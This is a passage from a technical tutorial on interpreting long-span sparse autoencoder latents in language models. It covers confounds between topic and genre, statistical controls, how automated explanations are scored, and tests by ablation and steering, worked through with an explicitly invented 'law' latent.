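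The approach works well as a topic model. For each latent, Girrbach and Akata learn a distribution over words that helps predict which words appear in documents where the latent is active, and they use it to produce a word list. On five text collections, a language model rated the lists for the model's 50 topics 77 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 70 for the best alternative. Such a list could suggest hypotheses about a long-span latent, but "plaintiff" and "hereby" would both appear on it whether the latent tracked the topic of law or the genre of court prose. Girrbach and Akata note that embeddings also carry sentiment, document length and style, which the latents may pick up.

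### Crossing topic with genre

To tell topic from genre, one needs documents in which the two vary separately, as they do in the invented corpus. The numbers are documents in which the latent fires at least once, out of 100 in each group:

| | Professional documents | Journalism |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Court opinions: 90 | Trial reports: 75 |
| Medicine | Case reports: 12 | Health stories: 5 |

The topic difference is the share of legal documents with activity minus the share of medical ones:

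$$\frac{90 + 75}{200} - \frac{12 + 5}{200} = 0.825 - 0.085 = 0.74$$

The genre difference compares the columns in the same way:

$$\frac{90 + 12}{200} - \frac{75 + 5}{200} = 0.51 - 0.40 = 0.11$$

The latent responds far more to topic than to genre. If the corpus had contained only court opinions and health stories, it would have shown a difference of 0.85, with no way to tell how much of it came from topic rather than genre.

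Pooling could have affected these figures, because a document counts as active even if the latent fires on only one token. Suppose a stricter rule, requiring activity on at least 5% of tokens, leaves 86 court opinions, 66 trial reports, 5 case reports and 1 health story counting as active. The topic difference would then be 0.73 and the genre difference 0.12, so the choice of rule would hardly matter here.

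Genre has nearly the same effect in law and medicine when measured in odds, the ratio of active to inactive documents. The odds are 9 to 1 for court opinions and 3 to 1 for trial reports, a threefold difference. The odds for the two medical groups differ by a factor of about 2.6. The difference in the number of active documents is larger in law (15) than in medicine (7), but there is little room for a large difference when almost no documents are active. The figures therefore don't show that the latent combines law and genre in some special way.

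The genre difference of 0.11 could arise even if the latent doesn't respond to genre. A trial report may spend half its length on the defendant's childhood, whereas a court opinion is about law nearly throughout. A latent that responds only to the topic of law would therefore fire less often in the trial reports. One way to check is to have readers mark the legal passages in both groups and compare the latent's activity on those passages only.

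The topic difference also has several possible explanations, because both legal groups concern trials. A latent for law, trials, crime or disputes between people would produce the same table. Adding more groups would separate these possibilities. Tax statutes and property deeds involve law without trials, detective stories involve crime without courts, and reports of strikes or divorces involve disputes without crime. "Law" is a reasonable name for the latent if it fires in the statutes and deeds as often as in the opinions, but the name should be narrower if it fires only where someone is on trial.

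"Professional documents" and "journalism" differ in register as well as genre. One can separate the two by rewriting a court opinion in plain English, which changes its register but not its genre. Jiang and colleagues similarly had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones, then looked for the latents whose frequency had changed most. For a casual tone, the top latent's label mentioned slang and informal speech, as expected. For an organised tone, the label described transitions between questions and answers "in educational content", and for an imaginative tone, it described groups gathering to share stories. The rewritten answers still responded to the same questions, so a change of tone can affect a latent even when its label names a subject or a setting.

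Some evidence suggests that latents for topic and style are separable. Jiang and colleagues also made 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. When they kept only latents whose labels matched one of these properties, the paragraphs grouped by that property, whereas ordinary text embeddings still grouped them by topic. The result concerns large sets of latents in a 70-billion-parameter model, so an individual latent could still mix topic and style.

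### Held-out sources and chance findings

If all the court opinions came from one website, their high count of 90 could be due to the website. Newspapers print both trial reports and health stories, so taking both from the same newspapers makes the difference between their counts, 75 and 5, hard to explain by source. The professional documents can't be matched this way because courts don't publish health stories. The best one can do is to draw them from many courts and many medical journals.

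Investigators should then use some sources to choose the latent, the pooling rule and any threshold, and use other sources to measure the differences. A latent that detects one newspaper's standard footer for court coverage would separate the groups well in that newspaper but poorly in other sources. Holding out documents from the same newspaper wouldn't reveal this problem, because the held-out court stories would have the same footer.

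Sources also affect how precise the results are. If all the documents were independent, the standard error of both differences would be

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_g \frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{100}} \approx 0.033$$

where $p_g$ is the active share in group $g$. The 95% intervals would be 0.68 to 0.80 for topic and 0.05 to 0.17 for genre. But documents from one source resemble each other. With $m$ documents per source and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Suppose each group has five sources of its own with 20 documents each, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The factor is 2.9, so 100 documents tell us about as much as 34 independent ones. The interval for topic widens to 0.63 to 0.85, and the one for genre now runs from about 0 to 0.22. The evidence for a topic effect survives easily, while the genre effect might be nothing.

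Another common summary is the AUC, which here is the probability that a random legal document scores higher than a random medical one, with ties counting half. It works for any pooled score. When the score only records whether the feature is active, the AUC is $0.5 + 0.74/2 = 0.87$, with an interval of 0.82 to 0.92 after correcting for sources. These intervals are rough because each group has only five sources, so resampling whole sources is a useful check.

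An AUC doesn't depend on how common each subject is, so a high one can be misleading when the subject is rare. Suppose 2% of the documents in a large corpus are about law, and the latent fires in the others as often as it does in medical documents. It would fire in 82.5% of the legal documents and 8.5% of the rest, so only about 17% of the documents in which it fired would be legal.

The calculation so far assumes that the investigator chose the latent before looking at these documents. More often, investigators search thousands of latents for the one that best separates two groups, and some latents will separate them by chance. For a single latent chosen in advance, a genre difference of 0.11 with a standard error of 0.033 would arise by chance about 8 times in 10,000. A search over 16,384 unrelated latents would turn up about 13 differences that extreme.

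Chance matches are more likely in small samples. With eight legal and eight medical documents, a latent that is unrelated to the subject and scores each document differently has a 1 in 12,870 chance of ranking all the legal ones first. Among 16,384 such latents, one would expect at least one to do so. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of latents searched, which here requires an effect of about 4.7 standard errors. The topic difference passes, at about 13 even with the wider errors, and the genre difference fails. A simpler method is to search for the best latent on half of the sources and test only that latent on the other half. The estimate from the second half also avoids the inflation that comes from picking the largest of many.

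### Separating language from script and subject

The invented corpus is entirely in English, so it can't show whether the latent depends on English. Translating the documents adds language as a third property to test. If, for example, the latent fires in 83 of the 100 court opinions after translation into French but in only 4 of the 100 translated health stories, it doesn't depend on English wording.

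If the latent had fired in only 3 of the French opinions, it might have been detecting English legal words or representing English legal writing. Inserting English legal terms into the French opinions would help to distinguish these possibilities, as would replacing those terms in the English opinions. A word detector should fire on the inserted terms and stop firing where the English terms were replaced, while a latent for English legal writing should stay inactive in the French opinions and keep firing in the altered English ones.

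A latent that seems to track a language may instead track its script. The Arabic latent of Bricken and colleagues, for example, could be responding to Arabic letters, which Persian and Urdu also use. Serbian is useful for testing this with Cyrillic because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A latent for Serbian should fire on both versions of a text, while a latent for Cyrillic should fire on the Cyrillic version and on Russian. As with the Georgian sentence, the comparison should use activity per sentence or per character.

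Language can also change within a document. When an English article quotes a French paragraph, a latent for French should be active during the quotation and stop soon after it. A single score for the whole document doesn't show this change, and using the latent's maximum activation as the score is especially misleading because it would mark the whole article as French.

### Changing the subject at a known token

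Whole documents show which texts activate a latent, but not how it responds when the subject changes. To measure that response, one can join two passages on different subjects and track the latent's activity before and after the join. The onset is how long the latent takes to reach its usual rate after its subject begins. The decay is how long it takes to return to its background rate after the subject ends.

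A long-span latent may be inactive at most tokens even within its own subject, so a single splice of a legal passage and a medical one is weak evidence. Its activation has to be averaged over many splices at each distance from the join. Running both orders, law then medicine and medicine then law, separates the effect of subject from that of position. Joining two legal passages from different documents serves as a control, since any drop in activation there comes from the break in the text rather than a change of subject.

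Suppose an investigator splices together 250-token passages from court opinions, where the hypothetical latent fires, and health stories, where it doesn't. The investigator makes 100 splices in each order. The latent is normally active on 26% of tokens in legal text. After a switch from medicine to law, it is active on 8% of the first 20 tokens, 19% of the next 40, and 26% from then on. After a switch from law to medicine, it is active on 10% of the first 20 tokens, 3% of the next 40, and almost none after that.

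The gradual onset suggests that the latent's activation depends on several words. The legal passages begin in the middle of a document and have legal words from the start, so a latent that responded only to the current word would reach its normal rate at once. The decay shows that legal text still influences the model's vectors, through attention, for some tokens after it ends.

If the latent had stayed at 26% through all 250 medical tokens, it might track how the window began, or the model might still treat the text as part of a legal document. A separator between the passages would help distinguish these two explanations. A sudden drop wouldn't prove that the model had lost the information, so the projection is worth plotting along with the activation.

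### Subject information in groups of latents

Luo and colleagues used spliced text to measure how well an SAE's latents indicate the current subject. They took equal-length segments on different subjects, such as astronomy and business ethics, from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions labeled by subject, and joined them together. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, to predict the subject at each token. They tested the probe on held-out documents and varied how many latents it could use.

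Exam questions are good for testing topic because the genre stays roughly the same while the subject changes. They control for genre imperfectly, since MMLU's European history questions typically quote long passages and its algebra questions are short and full of symbols. The table gives AUCs for Gemma-2-2B.

| What the probe uses | 1% of latents | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BatchTopK SAE, random latents | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
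| The same SAE with a running average | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, random latents | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest latents first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

In the Persistent SAE, the 1% of latents that fade most slowly contain nearly all the subject information that the probe can detect. Luo and colleagues selected these 164 latents without subject labels, and these latents did nearly as well as latents selected with labels. Slow fading is therefore a useful way to find latents that contain subject information.

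The second row comes from the ordinary SAE, with each activation replaced by a running average in which a past token's weight halves about every seven tokens. With all latents available, it scores 0.91, against 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. Luo and colleagues count it as a weaker method because the averaging ruins the reconstruction, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the subject. Ordinary latents evidently hold a good deal of subject information that shows up only after averaging over neighbouring tokens.

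In the ordinary SAE, information about subject is thinly spread, since a random 1% of latents predicts subject barely better than chance. A few latents could still predict it very well, because a random draw would usually miss them. Luo and colleagues used subject labels to rank latents only in the Persistent SAE, so the comparison doesn't show how well the best 164 latents in the ordinary SAE would do.

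Luo and colleagues also examined groups of latents directly. For each latent in the Persistent SAE, they counted how often every other latent fired within 16 tokens of it and divided that count by the number expected by chance. They treated the eight latents with the highest ratios as its partners. In the examples they show, latents that share partners form recognisable groups for sports, clinical studies and family.

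They then took 256-token segments of MMLU questions and followed each with a new document, once on the same subject and once on a different one. For every latent that had fired in the first segment, they compared activity in the two continuations. The latent's partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, and this difference persisted 128 to 256 tokens into the new document. The latent itself showed a smaller difference. Randomly chosen latents that matched the partners in firing frequency and rate of fading showed no difference.

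Both continuations start a new document, so document continuity can't explain the gap. The gap is good evidence that the groups follow something about the subject, but not that the model retains information from the first segment for 256 tokens, since that segment is the same in both cases and the new document supplies its own astronomy or ethics. The new document also shares vocabulary with the old one, so the groups might follow the subject's usual words. Replacing those words in the continuation would test that.

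Luo and colleagues conclude that groups of latents together hold more subject information than single latents do. The weaker result for the original latent fits this conclusion, but it may arise partly because the partners are more specialised. Partners have high ratios of observed to expected firing, which rare and specific latents reach more easily than common ones. The random controls match the partners in frequency, but the original latent may not. Repeating the comparison with latents and partners of equal frequency would help.

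If the conclusion holds, a test of one latent can understate what the model represents. The invented latent doesn't fire in 10 of the 100 court opinions. An investigator could use separate documents to identify its partners, then pool their activations in those 10. If the partners are active in nine, the model probably represents the legal subject in those nine, and the invented latent's inactivity there reflects how the SAE divides the subject among its latents. If the partners are inactive too, the 10 opinions may lack the property that the whole group tracks, and reading them is the quickest way to find out what the label "law" leaves out.

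## Writing and scoring an explanation

"Law" is a guess about when the invented latent is active, and a person used four groups of documents to make it. An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model do this work, a practice called automated interpretation. The model reads examples of text on which a latent is active and writes an explanation. The same model or a second one then uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active in text that wasn't used to write it. The explanation's score is the accuracy of these predictions. Bills and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2023 for single neurons, and it has become standard for SAEs.

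The explaining model usually gets only a few short examples. In *Group-SAE* (2024), it gets 10 passages that activate the latent and 10 random ones, each 32 tokens long. Jiang and colleagues used labels written from the same numbers of active and inactive phrases, but some labels were bad, so they had to relabel the latents that mattered most to their results.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares several ways of scoring explanations. In detection, the scoring model reads a passage and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the active ones. An explanation that names the right tokens but not the right contexts can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common. An explanation of a long-span latent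 would probably score better on detection than on fuzzing, since "text about court cases" identifies the documents but not the active tokens.

### Where the procedure fails for long-span latents

A 32-token passage is far shorter than the spans in question. The invented latent is active on about 26% of tokens in the documents where it fires, so a passage of that length would typically contain one run of eight active tokens. The passage would not show where such runs began or that they continue to the end of the document. Short passages also make the scoring model's predictions less accurate. Suppose the latent fires during a trial report's account of the defendant's childhood because of what came earlier in the report. A scoring model given only 32 tokens about a childhood will predict no activity, so the explanation "text about court cases" will get a lower score even though it describes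 the passage correctly.

Choosing only the examples with the highest activation can also hide other contexts where a latent fires. If the invented latent's 20 strongest examples all come from court opinions that contain "plaintiff", they give an explaining model no evidence that the latent also fires in newspaper reports. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses 40 examples, four from each of ten levels of activation. This helps, but a few documents could still supply most of the examples, so a long-span latent also needs a limit of one example per document.

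Token-by-token scoring penalises even a perfect description of the context. If a scoring model applies "text about court cases" without error to the invented corpus, it predicts activity on all 100,000 tokens of the 200 legal documents. The latent is active on only 24,000 tokens in the corpus, so at least 76,000 of the predictions are wrong, and the correlation between prediction and activity can't exceed 0.37. An explanation of a latent that fires on every "plaintiff" and nowhere else could score close to 1. If spurious localisation causes the gaps in the invented latent's activity, the explanation is right about the property but scores low because of how the SAE was built.

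Finally, random inactive passages are too easy to reject. In a corpus where 2% of the documents are about law, 50 random negatives will include about one legal passage at most. A scorer given "law", "crime" or "court opinions" as the explanation would reject nearly all of the others, so the score can't show which explanation is best. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 harder negatives, passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction fires. These need care with long-span latents, because a narrow latent for case citations may fire where a broad legal latent has a gap, and the "negative" would then come from the middle of a court opinion.

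### A GPT-2 latent with two explanations

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents, lists two automatic explanations for latent 3558 in an SAE for layer 9 of GPT-2 Small (9-res-jb/3558). GPT-3.5-turbo described it as "long stretches of consecutive tokens without spaces or special characters", and GPT-4o-mini described it as the indefinite article "a" in various contexts. Only the first explanation would make it a long-span latent, since the second describes a single token.

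We can't confirm either explanation from the entry because it has no examples to read. It lists "No Known Activations", although the latent is evidently not dead. Its density is 0.116% over 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3,650 active tokens.

The entry gives some indirect evidence for "a". It lists the words that the latent's decoder direction most directly promotes, including "lengthy", "brief", "protracted", "hiatus", "prolonged", "decade" and "month". All of these can follow "a", and most concern length of time, so the latent may fire on "a" where a phrase about duration is likely to come next, as in "after a lengthy delay". This is only an inference, because the words a latent promotes come after the token that activates it. Even if it is right, GPT-4o-mini's explanation is too broad. The word "a" makes up roughly 2% of English text, so a latent with a density of 0.116% must be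 inactive on most occurrences of the word.

GPT-4o-mini also gave this explanation to latent 8558 in the same SAE. Neuronpedia's other entry for that latent is from GPT-3.5-turbo, which had described it as authority figures in controversies or conflicts. Another latent on Neuronpedia has two explanations that both concern "a", and it promotes "plethora", "bunch", "slew" and "handful". An explanation that fits several latents can score well for each without identifying what makes any one of them fire.

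Anyone who runs the SAE could quickly check GPT-3.5-turbo's explanation of latent 3558 by collecting the tokens on which the latent is active and measuring how long each consecutive run lasts. The runs should be long if the explanation is right, but nearly all should be one token long if the latent fires only on "a".

### Do slow latents have worse explanations?

Luo and colleagues compared explanation scores for the slowest 1% of latents in their Persistent SAE with scores for the fastest 50%. GPT-4o-mini wrote each explanation from the contexts where the latent was most active, then predicted whether the latent's activation would exceed a threshold in held-out contexts. The table also gives how sharply activations jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's own vector.

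| Model | Score, slow | Score, fast | Jumps, slow | Jumps, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.206 | 0.215 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.263 | 0.202 |

Explanations of slow latents are clearly worse at predicting activity than explanations of other latents. Luo and colleagues attribute this to using a score designed for individual tokens on latents that persist. They scored each latent's activation at the current token, not the accumulated signal that carries the subject information. Slow latents also tend to fire on punctuation, which would make their activity hard to predict from a topic description.

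The jumps only partly support this account. On Gemma, the slow latents' activations are more erratic than the fast ones', as one would expect if erratic firing lowered the score. On Pythia, the two groups are about equally erratic, yet the gap in scores is almost as large as on Gemma, so something else must be contributing to it. Fast latents often respond to a fixed string, such as "U.S. Pat. No.", and a string may be easier to describe than a theme.

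Individual slow latents can score very well. One on Pythia, for weather conditions and climate phenomena, scored 1.00. But Luo and colleagues show only examples that scored above 0.85, so we can't infer from them that high scores are typical.

It is also unclear how many of these latents are long-span. Of the ten slow latents that Luo and colleagues describe, the slowest to fade is on Gemma. It keeps 0.918 of its carried signal at each token, so it loses half in about eight tokens. The slowest on Pythia keeps 0.703 and loses half in about two tokens. A latent can last longer by firing again, but "slow" here only means slow compared with the other latents in the same SAE.

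The scores show that slow latents are harder to predict token by token, but not that they are less interpretable. Scoring the same latents on whole contexts and on the accumulated signal would be a fairer test. If the gap between slow latents and the others closed, then token-level scoring caused it. If the gap remained, slow latents might mix several properties or represent different things in different documents, so no single description would fit them.

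### Scoring whole contexts

Wang and colleagues use a score of this kind. The scoring model gets an explanation and eight contexts of 128 tokens, four in which the latent is active and four in which it isn't, and selects the ones that should activate the latent. If $r^+$ is the share of active contexts it selects and $r^-$ is the share of inactive contexts it leaves out, the score is their harmonic mean:

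$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

If the model selects three of the four active contexts and correctly leaves out all four inactive ones, the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 1}{0.75 + 1} \approx 0.86$$

The harmonic mean is low if either $r^+$ or $r^-$ is low. For example, an explanation as vague as "English text" might lead the model to select all eight contexts. Half of those selections would be right, but the explanation would score 0 because $r^- = 0$.

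Eight contexts give only a coarse score for a single latent. Missing one more active context would lower the score from 0.86 to 0.67, and a model that tossed a coin for each context would average about 0.43. Wang and colleagues average over 1,000 latents, which smooths out this coarseness. Someone studying a single latent needs more contexts, perhaps 50 of each kind.

Their instructions to the explaining model suit long-span latents but may mislead it about latents that fire on single tokens. They tell the model to treat each context as a single unit, look for a shared topic, domain, style, intent or function, and not search for a trigger token. A latent that fires only on the word "plaintiff" would get an explanation like "legal proceedings". If the inactive contexts came from other subjects, this wrong explanation would score highly.

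A latent can also be scored without an explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) has a model pick the odd one out from five passages, four that activate the latent and one that doesn't, so guessing is right 20% of the time. The active tokens are highlighted, and the odd passage has about as many random tokens highlighted so the model can't identify it by counting highlights. The test shows full contexts, because many latents fire on several tokens, and is repeated at ten levels of activation. For a long-span latent, this would show whether weakly activating passages from different documents have anything in common. But a random odd passage is as easy to reject as any other random negative, so success wouldn't show whether the latent tracks topic or genre.

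### Testing the latent on new text

A good explanation score doesn't guarantee that a latent will fire on new text that fits the explanation. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) looks at latents that are active on a noun but switch off when an adjective is added. These latents had about the same explanation scores as latents that stayed on, with averages often within each other's error bars.

A more direct test is to write new texts that fit the explanation and measure what share of them activate the latent. This share is the latent's sensitivity. A low share could come from a flaw in either the explanation or the latent, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) leave the explanation out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activate a latent and have it write 10 similar ones. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description to the prompt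 made the new snippets less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

The researchers applied the test to 2,061 latents from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about a million latents. Most did well, but of the 1,347 latents with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new snippets, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the snippets were the problem, they had people rate some that had failed to activate a latent. The raters couldn't distinguish 79% of these from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of snippets that did activate the latent.

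Average sensitivity was lower for larger SAEs, at 0.85–0.87 for those with a million latents compared with 0.92–0.94 for those with about 65,000. A long-span latent from a very large SAE may therefore fail to activate on more of the documents that seem to match it.

These figures probably provide little direct evidence about long-span latents. Each snippet contains only the active token and ten tokens on either side, and Tian and colleagues dropped any latent that stayed inactive on more than 10% of its own shortened examples. They acknowledge that this may favour latents that don't depend on long contexts. The invented latent would probably be dropped. After a switch from medicine to law, it is active on 8% of the first 20 tokens. If it behaved the same way on isolated snippets and fired independently on each token, it would activate on about 81% of 20-token snippets. Because its activity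 comes in runs, the real share would be lower.

Whole documents avoid this problem, and two sets are worth generating, one from the explanation and one from real examples. If the latent fires on the second set but not the first, the explanation is probably wrong. If the latent fires on neither set, it is insensitive or the real examples share something the writing model failed to copy, such as a website's footer.

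### A protocol for long-span latents

The following procedure puts these repairs together. It is a proposal and not an established standard.

1. Divide the documents by source, using some sources to write the explanation and others to score it.
2. Give the explaining model whole documents with the activation marked at every token. Take them from across the range of average activation, one example per document, and include inactive documents on the same topic. Twenty documents of 500 tokens come to only 10,000 tokens.
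3. Ask for the explanation's scope, how soon the latent starts and stops, how much of the text it is active on, and known exceptions.
4. Have a different model predict which held-out documents activate the latent. Choose these documents for their content, without looking at the latent's activity, so that they include near misses such as detective stories and tax statutes. Report the results for each kind of document as well as the overall score.
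5. Score the pattern within documents separately, so that gaps in activity don't count against a correct description of the topic.
6. Generate new documents just inside and just outside the stated scope, and measure how often the latent fires in each.

Step 3 needs more room than most prompts allow. Wang and colleagues limit explanations to 30 words, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* specifies one sentence. Either is enough for an explanation like "the word 'white'", but not for describing a latent with a delayed start and a list of exceptions.

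### Two explanations of the invented latent

A model that saw only the strongest examples of the invented latent might write this:

> Legal terms such as "plaintiff", "appellant" and "affirmed" in court opinions.

The terms do appear in those examples, but replacing 20 of them left the latent active in most of the court opinions. The description also omits the trial reports. A better explanation would be:

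> This feature fires on text about court cases, in 90 of 100 court opinions and 75 of 100 newspaper reports, including opinions translated into French. It is active on about a quarter of tokens, in short runs. It reaches its usual rate about 60 tokens after legal text begins and is almost always off 60 tokens after it ends. Legal vocabulary contributes but isn't required. The feature also fires in 12 of 100 clinical case reports and 5 of 100 health stories, for unknown reasons. It hasn't been tested on law outside the courts.

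Under the usual procedure, if the active examples were all court opinions and the negatives were all cooking articles, both explanations would classify every document correctly and score 1.00.

The two explanations score differently on the full corpus. Read literally, the first predicts activity only in the 100 court opinions. It is right about 90 of the 182 active documents and 208 of the 218 inactive ones, and the harmonic mean of those two rates is 0.65. The second predicts activity in all 200 legal documents. It is right about 165 active documents and 183 inactive ones, for a score of 0.87. Its 35 false positives are all legal documents in which the latent never fires, so these are the ones to read before revising the explanation.

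The single word "law" would also score 0.87, so this corpus can't show whether the longer explanation is right to mention courts.

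## Testing what the latent does to the model's output

A good explanation predicts where the hypothetical latent fires, but the model may not use the latent's direction. For example, an early layer can add a component to the vectors of legal text that no later layer uses. The latent would still fire on court opinions and its explanation would still score well, and testing the explanation on any other documents would not reveal that the direction is unused.

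To test how a latent affects the output, an investigator changes the model's vectors along the latent's decoder direction and compares the output with that of an unmodified run. Ablation removes the direction's contribution, and steering adds more of it. For example, if ablation makes the model worse at predicting legal text, the model was relying on the direction. If steering turns a health story into a story about a lawsuit, the model responds to the direction but may not rely on it in ordinary text.

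### Removing a direction and adding one

One method covers both. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, take it from Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude. They set the latent's activation to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode, and add back the part of the vector that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the one latent cancels out, which leaves

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

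Setting $\alpha$ to 0 ablates the latent, and setting it above the latent's usual activation steers with it.

For a long-span latent, this kind of ablation can remove too little. Where the latent is off, $f_i$ is already 0 and the vector doesn't change, even if the projection is still raised. Changing the projection itself reaches those tokens too. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length one, then

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (m - \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

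sets the projection to $m$ at every token, and $m$ can be its average in documents on other subjects. The drawback is that this also removes whatever other latents contribute along the same direction.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives an example of what ablation can uncover. Some dense latents in layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B fire in no readable pattern, and the tokens they promote are mostly junk. The researchers set the vector's component along each of these latents' directions to a constant and measured the change in the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. As a control, they did the same with 50 randomly chosen latents. Several of the directions changed the entropy much more than the random ones did, and latent 14325 stood out. So these latents affect how confident the model is, though this isn't apparent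 from the text they fire on.

### One token or the whole span

Information about a document's subject is present at hundreds of positions. If an investigator ablates the latent's direction at one comma in a French judgment, attention heads in later layers can still read that information from other tokens. A null result at one token is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction. Ablating it throughout the text is a better test, but later layers may still recompute the subject from the words. Ablating the matching direction in each of those layers too would prevent this, if the investigator can identify it.

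Steering at one token tests whether the direction affects the next word or two. Steering at every token tests whether it can set the subject of a passage, but it may also push the model into a state that never occurs in real text. The invented latent is normally active on about a quarter of tokens, so adding its usual activation at every token produces nearly four times the normal total activation. This matters less if the gaps in its activity are spurious.

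### How hard to push

Adding too little of the latent's direction does nothing, and adding too much makes the model produce repetition or gibberish. The latent's activations in ordinary text give a sensible starting point for choosing the amount. The invented latent's projection averages 6 where the latent is on and about 1.5 where it is off, so adding 4.5 along its direction moves a typical "off" token to the usual "on" level.

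Latents differ in how strongly they must be steered to change the model's output. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the strength needed can be partly predicted from the SAE's weights, using how crowded a latent's decoder direction is by its neighbours. The rank correlations reached about 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, this crowding predicted whether a latent would respond at all, but not which of the responsive latents needed stronger steering. In deep layers, the strength needed was often beyond the range tested. A latent that does nothing at one strength may need a higher one, so it is worth trying several and reporting all of them.

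### Controls, and the invented latent

Any large change to a model's vectors alters its output, so the latent's effect needs to be compared with a control. The usual control is a random direction of the same length, but it is a weak one. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a random push of 4.5 moves the vector by only about 0.1 along any particular direction that the model uses. Directions from other latents are a stricter control, because the model is more likely to use them. These latents should have about the same density as the latent under test, and preferably similar persistence, and the pushes should be the same size.

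Suppose an investigator ablates the invented latent's projection at every token of the 100 court opinions. The model's loss on the 20 legal terms rises by 0.08. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, this would lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.46. The loss on all other words rises by 0.01. Ablating each of ten other latents of similar density raises the loss on the legal terms by between 0.01 and 0.03. The model therefore uses the direction to predict legal words, though it evidently has other ways of predicting them.

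For the steering test, the investigator takes the 95 health stories in which the latent never fires, cuts each one halfway, and has the model continue it. A judge who doesn't know which continuations are steered counts how many turn to a legal matter and how many stop making sense:

| Direction added | Turn to a legal matter | Stop making sense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Random direction, 4.5 at every new token | 3 | 0 |
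| Ten latents of similar density, 4.5 at every new token | 2 to 7 for each | 0 to 2 for each |
| Invented latent, 4.5 at the last token of the prompt only | 6 | 0 |
| Invented latent, 4.5 at every new token | 33 | 2 |
| Invented latent, 9 at every new token | 51 | 22 |

Pushing the latent at a single token gives results indistinguishable from the controls, so that test alone would have made the latent look inert. Applying the same push at every new token raises the number of legal continuations well above any control. Doubling the push raises it further, but nearly a quarter of the stories become incoherent, so the weaker setting is better evidence.

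The continuations can also help determine whether the latent represents law in general or only court cases, which the four groups of documents did not settle. Suppose 29 of the 33 legal continuations concern lawsuits or trials and four concern regulations. This favours "court cases" only slightly, because a lawsuit is the most natural way for the law to enter a story about a hospital. A better test would be to steer a story about buying a house and see whether the model writes about deeds and contracts, which would support "law", or puts the buyers in front of a judge, which would support "court cases".

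### Are SAE latents any good at steering?

A failed test means little if SAE directions are poor at steering in general. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) supports this concern by comparing SAEs with much simpler methods. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on whether it followed the instruction, and on whether it included the target concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer that never mentions the concept gets 0.

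Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, while steering with SAE latents scored 0.165. Prompting is the obvious way to get text about baseball, but it doesn't test a direction, so its success has little bearing on interpretation. Difference-in-means is a more relevant comparison. It steers with the average vector from texts that contain the concept minus the average from texts that don't, and it scored 0.239 without needing an SAE. Choosing latents that classified the concept better didn't improve the SAE results.

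Both scores are very low, so the comparison is mostly between two methods that usually failed. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their concepts came from automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about latents for topics or genres.

The later paper *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) traces much of the SAEs' poor result to the choice of latents. Picking latents for their influence on the output closed most of the gap. What a latent responds to in the input poorly predicted how well it steered. A latent could therefore track legal text faithfully and have almost no effect when added. Its label would still correctly describe what activates it, but the investigator could not claim that the latent makes the model write about law.

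Jørgensen and Hansen come closest to testing long-span latents. They labelled latents by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, then searched for the threshold that best predicted a tag. The lowest threshold they tried was 5%, so a latent had to be active on more than 10 tokens of a 200-token post to count. This favours latents that stay active over those that fire on one word. They then steered Gemma-2-9B at every token, tuning the strength separately for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had used the same strength for all latents.

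On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as high as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, did in AxBench, though still below prompting. Some of the gain came from easier concepts, since prompting also improved with the simpler labels. But easier labels can't fully explain why steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which is the part of the score that depends on the label.

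Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered latents by their predicted influence on the output, and dropping this filter hardly lowered the scores. This counts slightly against the view that a latent's activity on the input doesn't predict how well it steers the output. Perhaps the model also uses latents that stay active through a post about baseball when it writes about baseball, while latents for single words more often only record what the model has just read. Nobody has compared the two kinds directly, so this is a guess.

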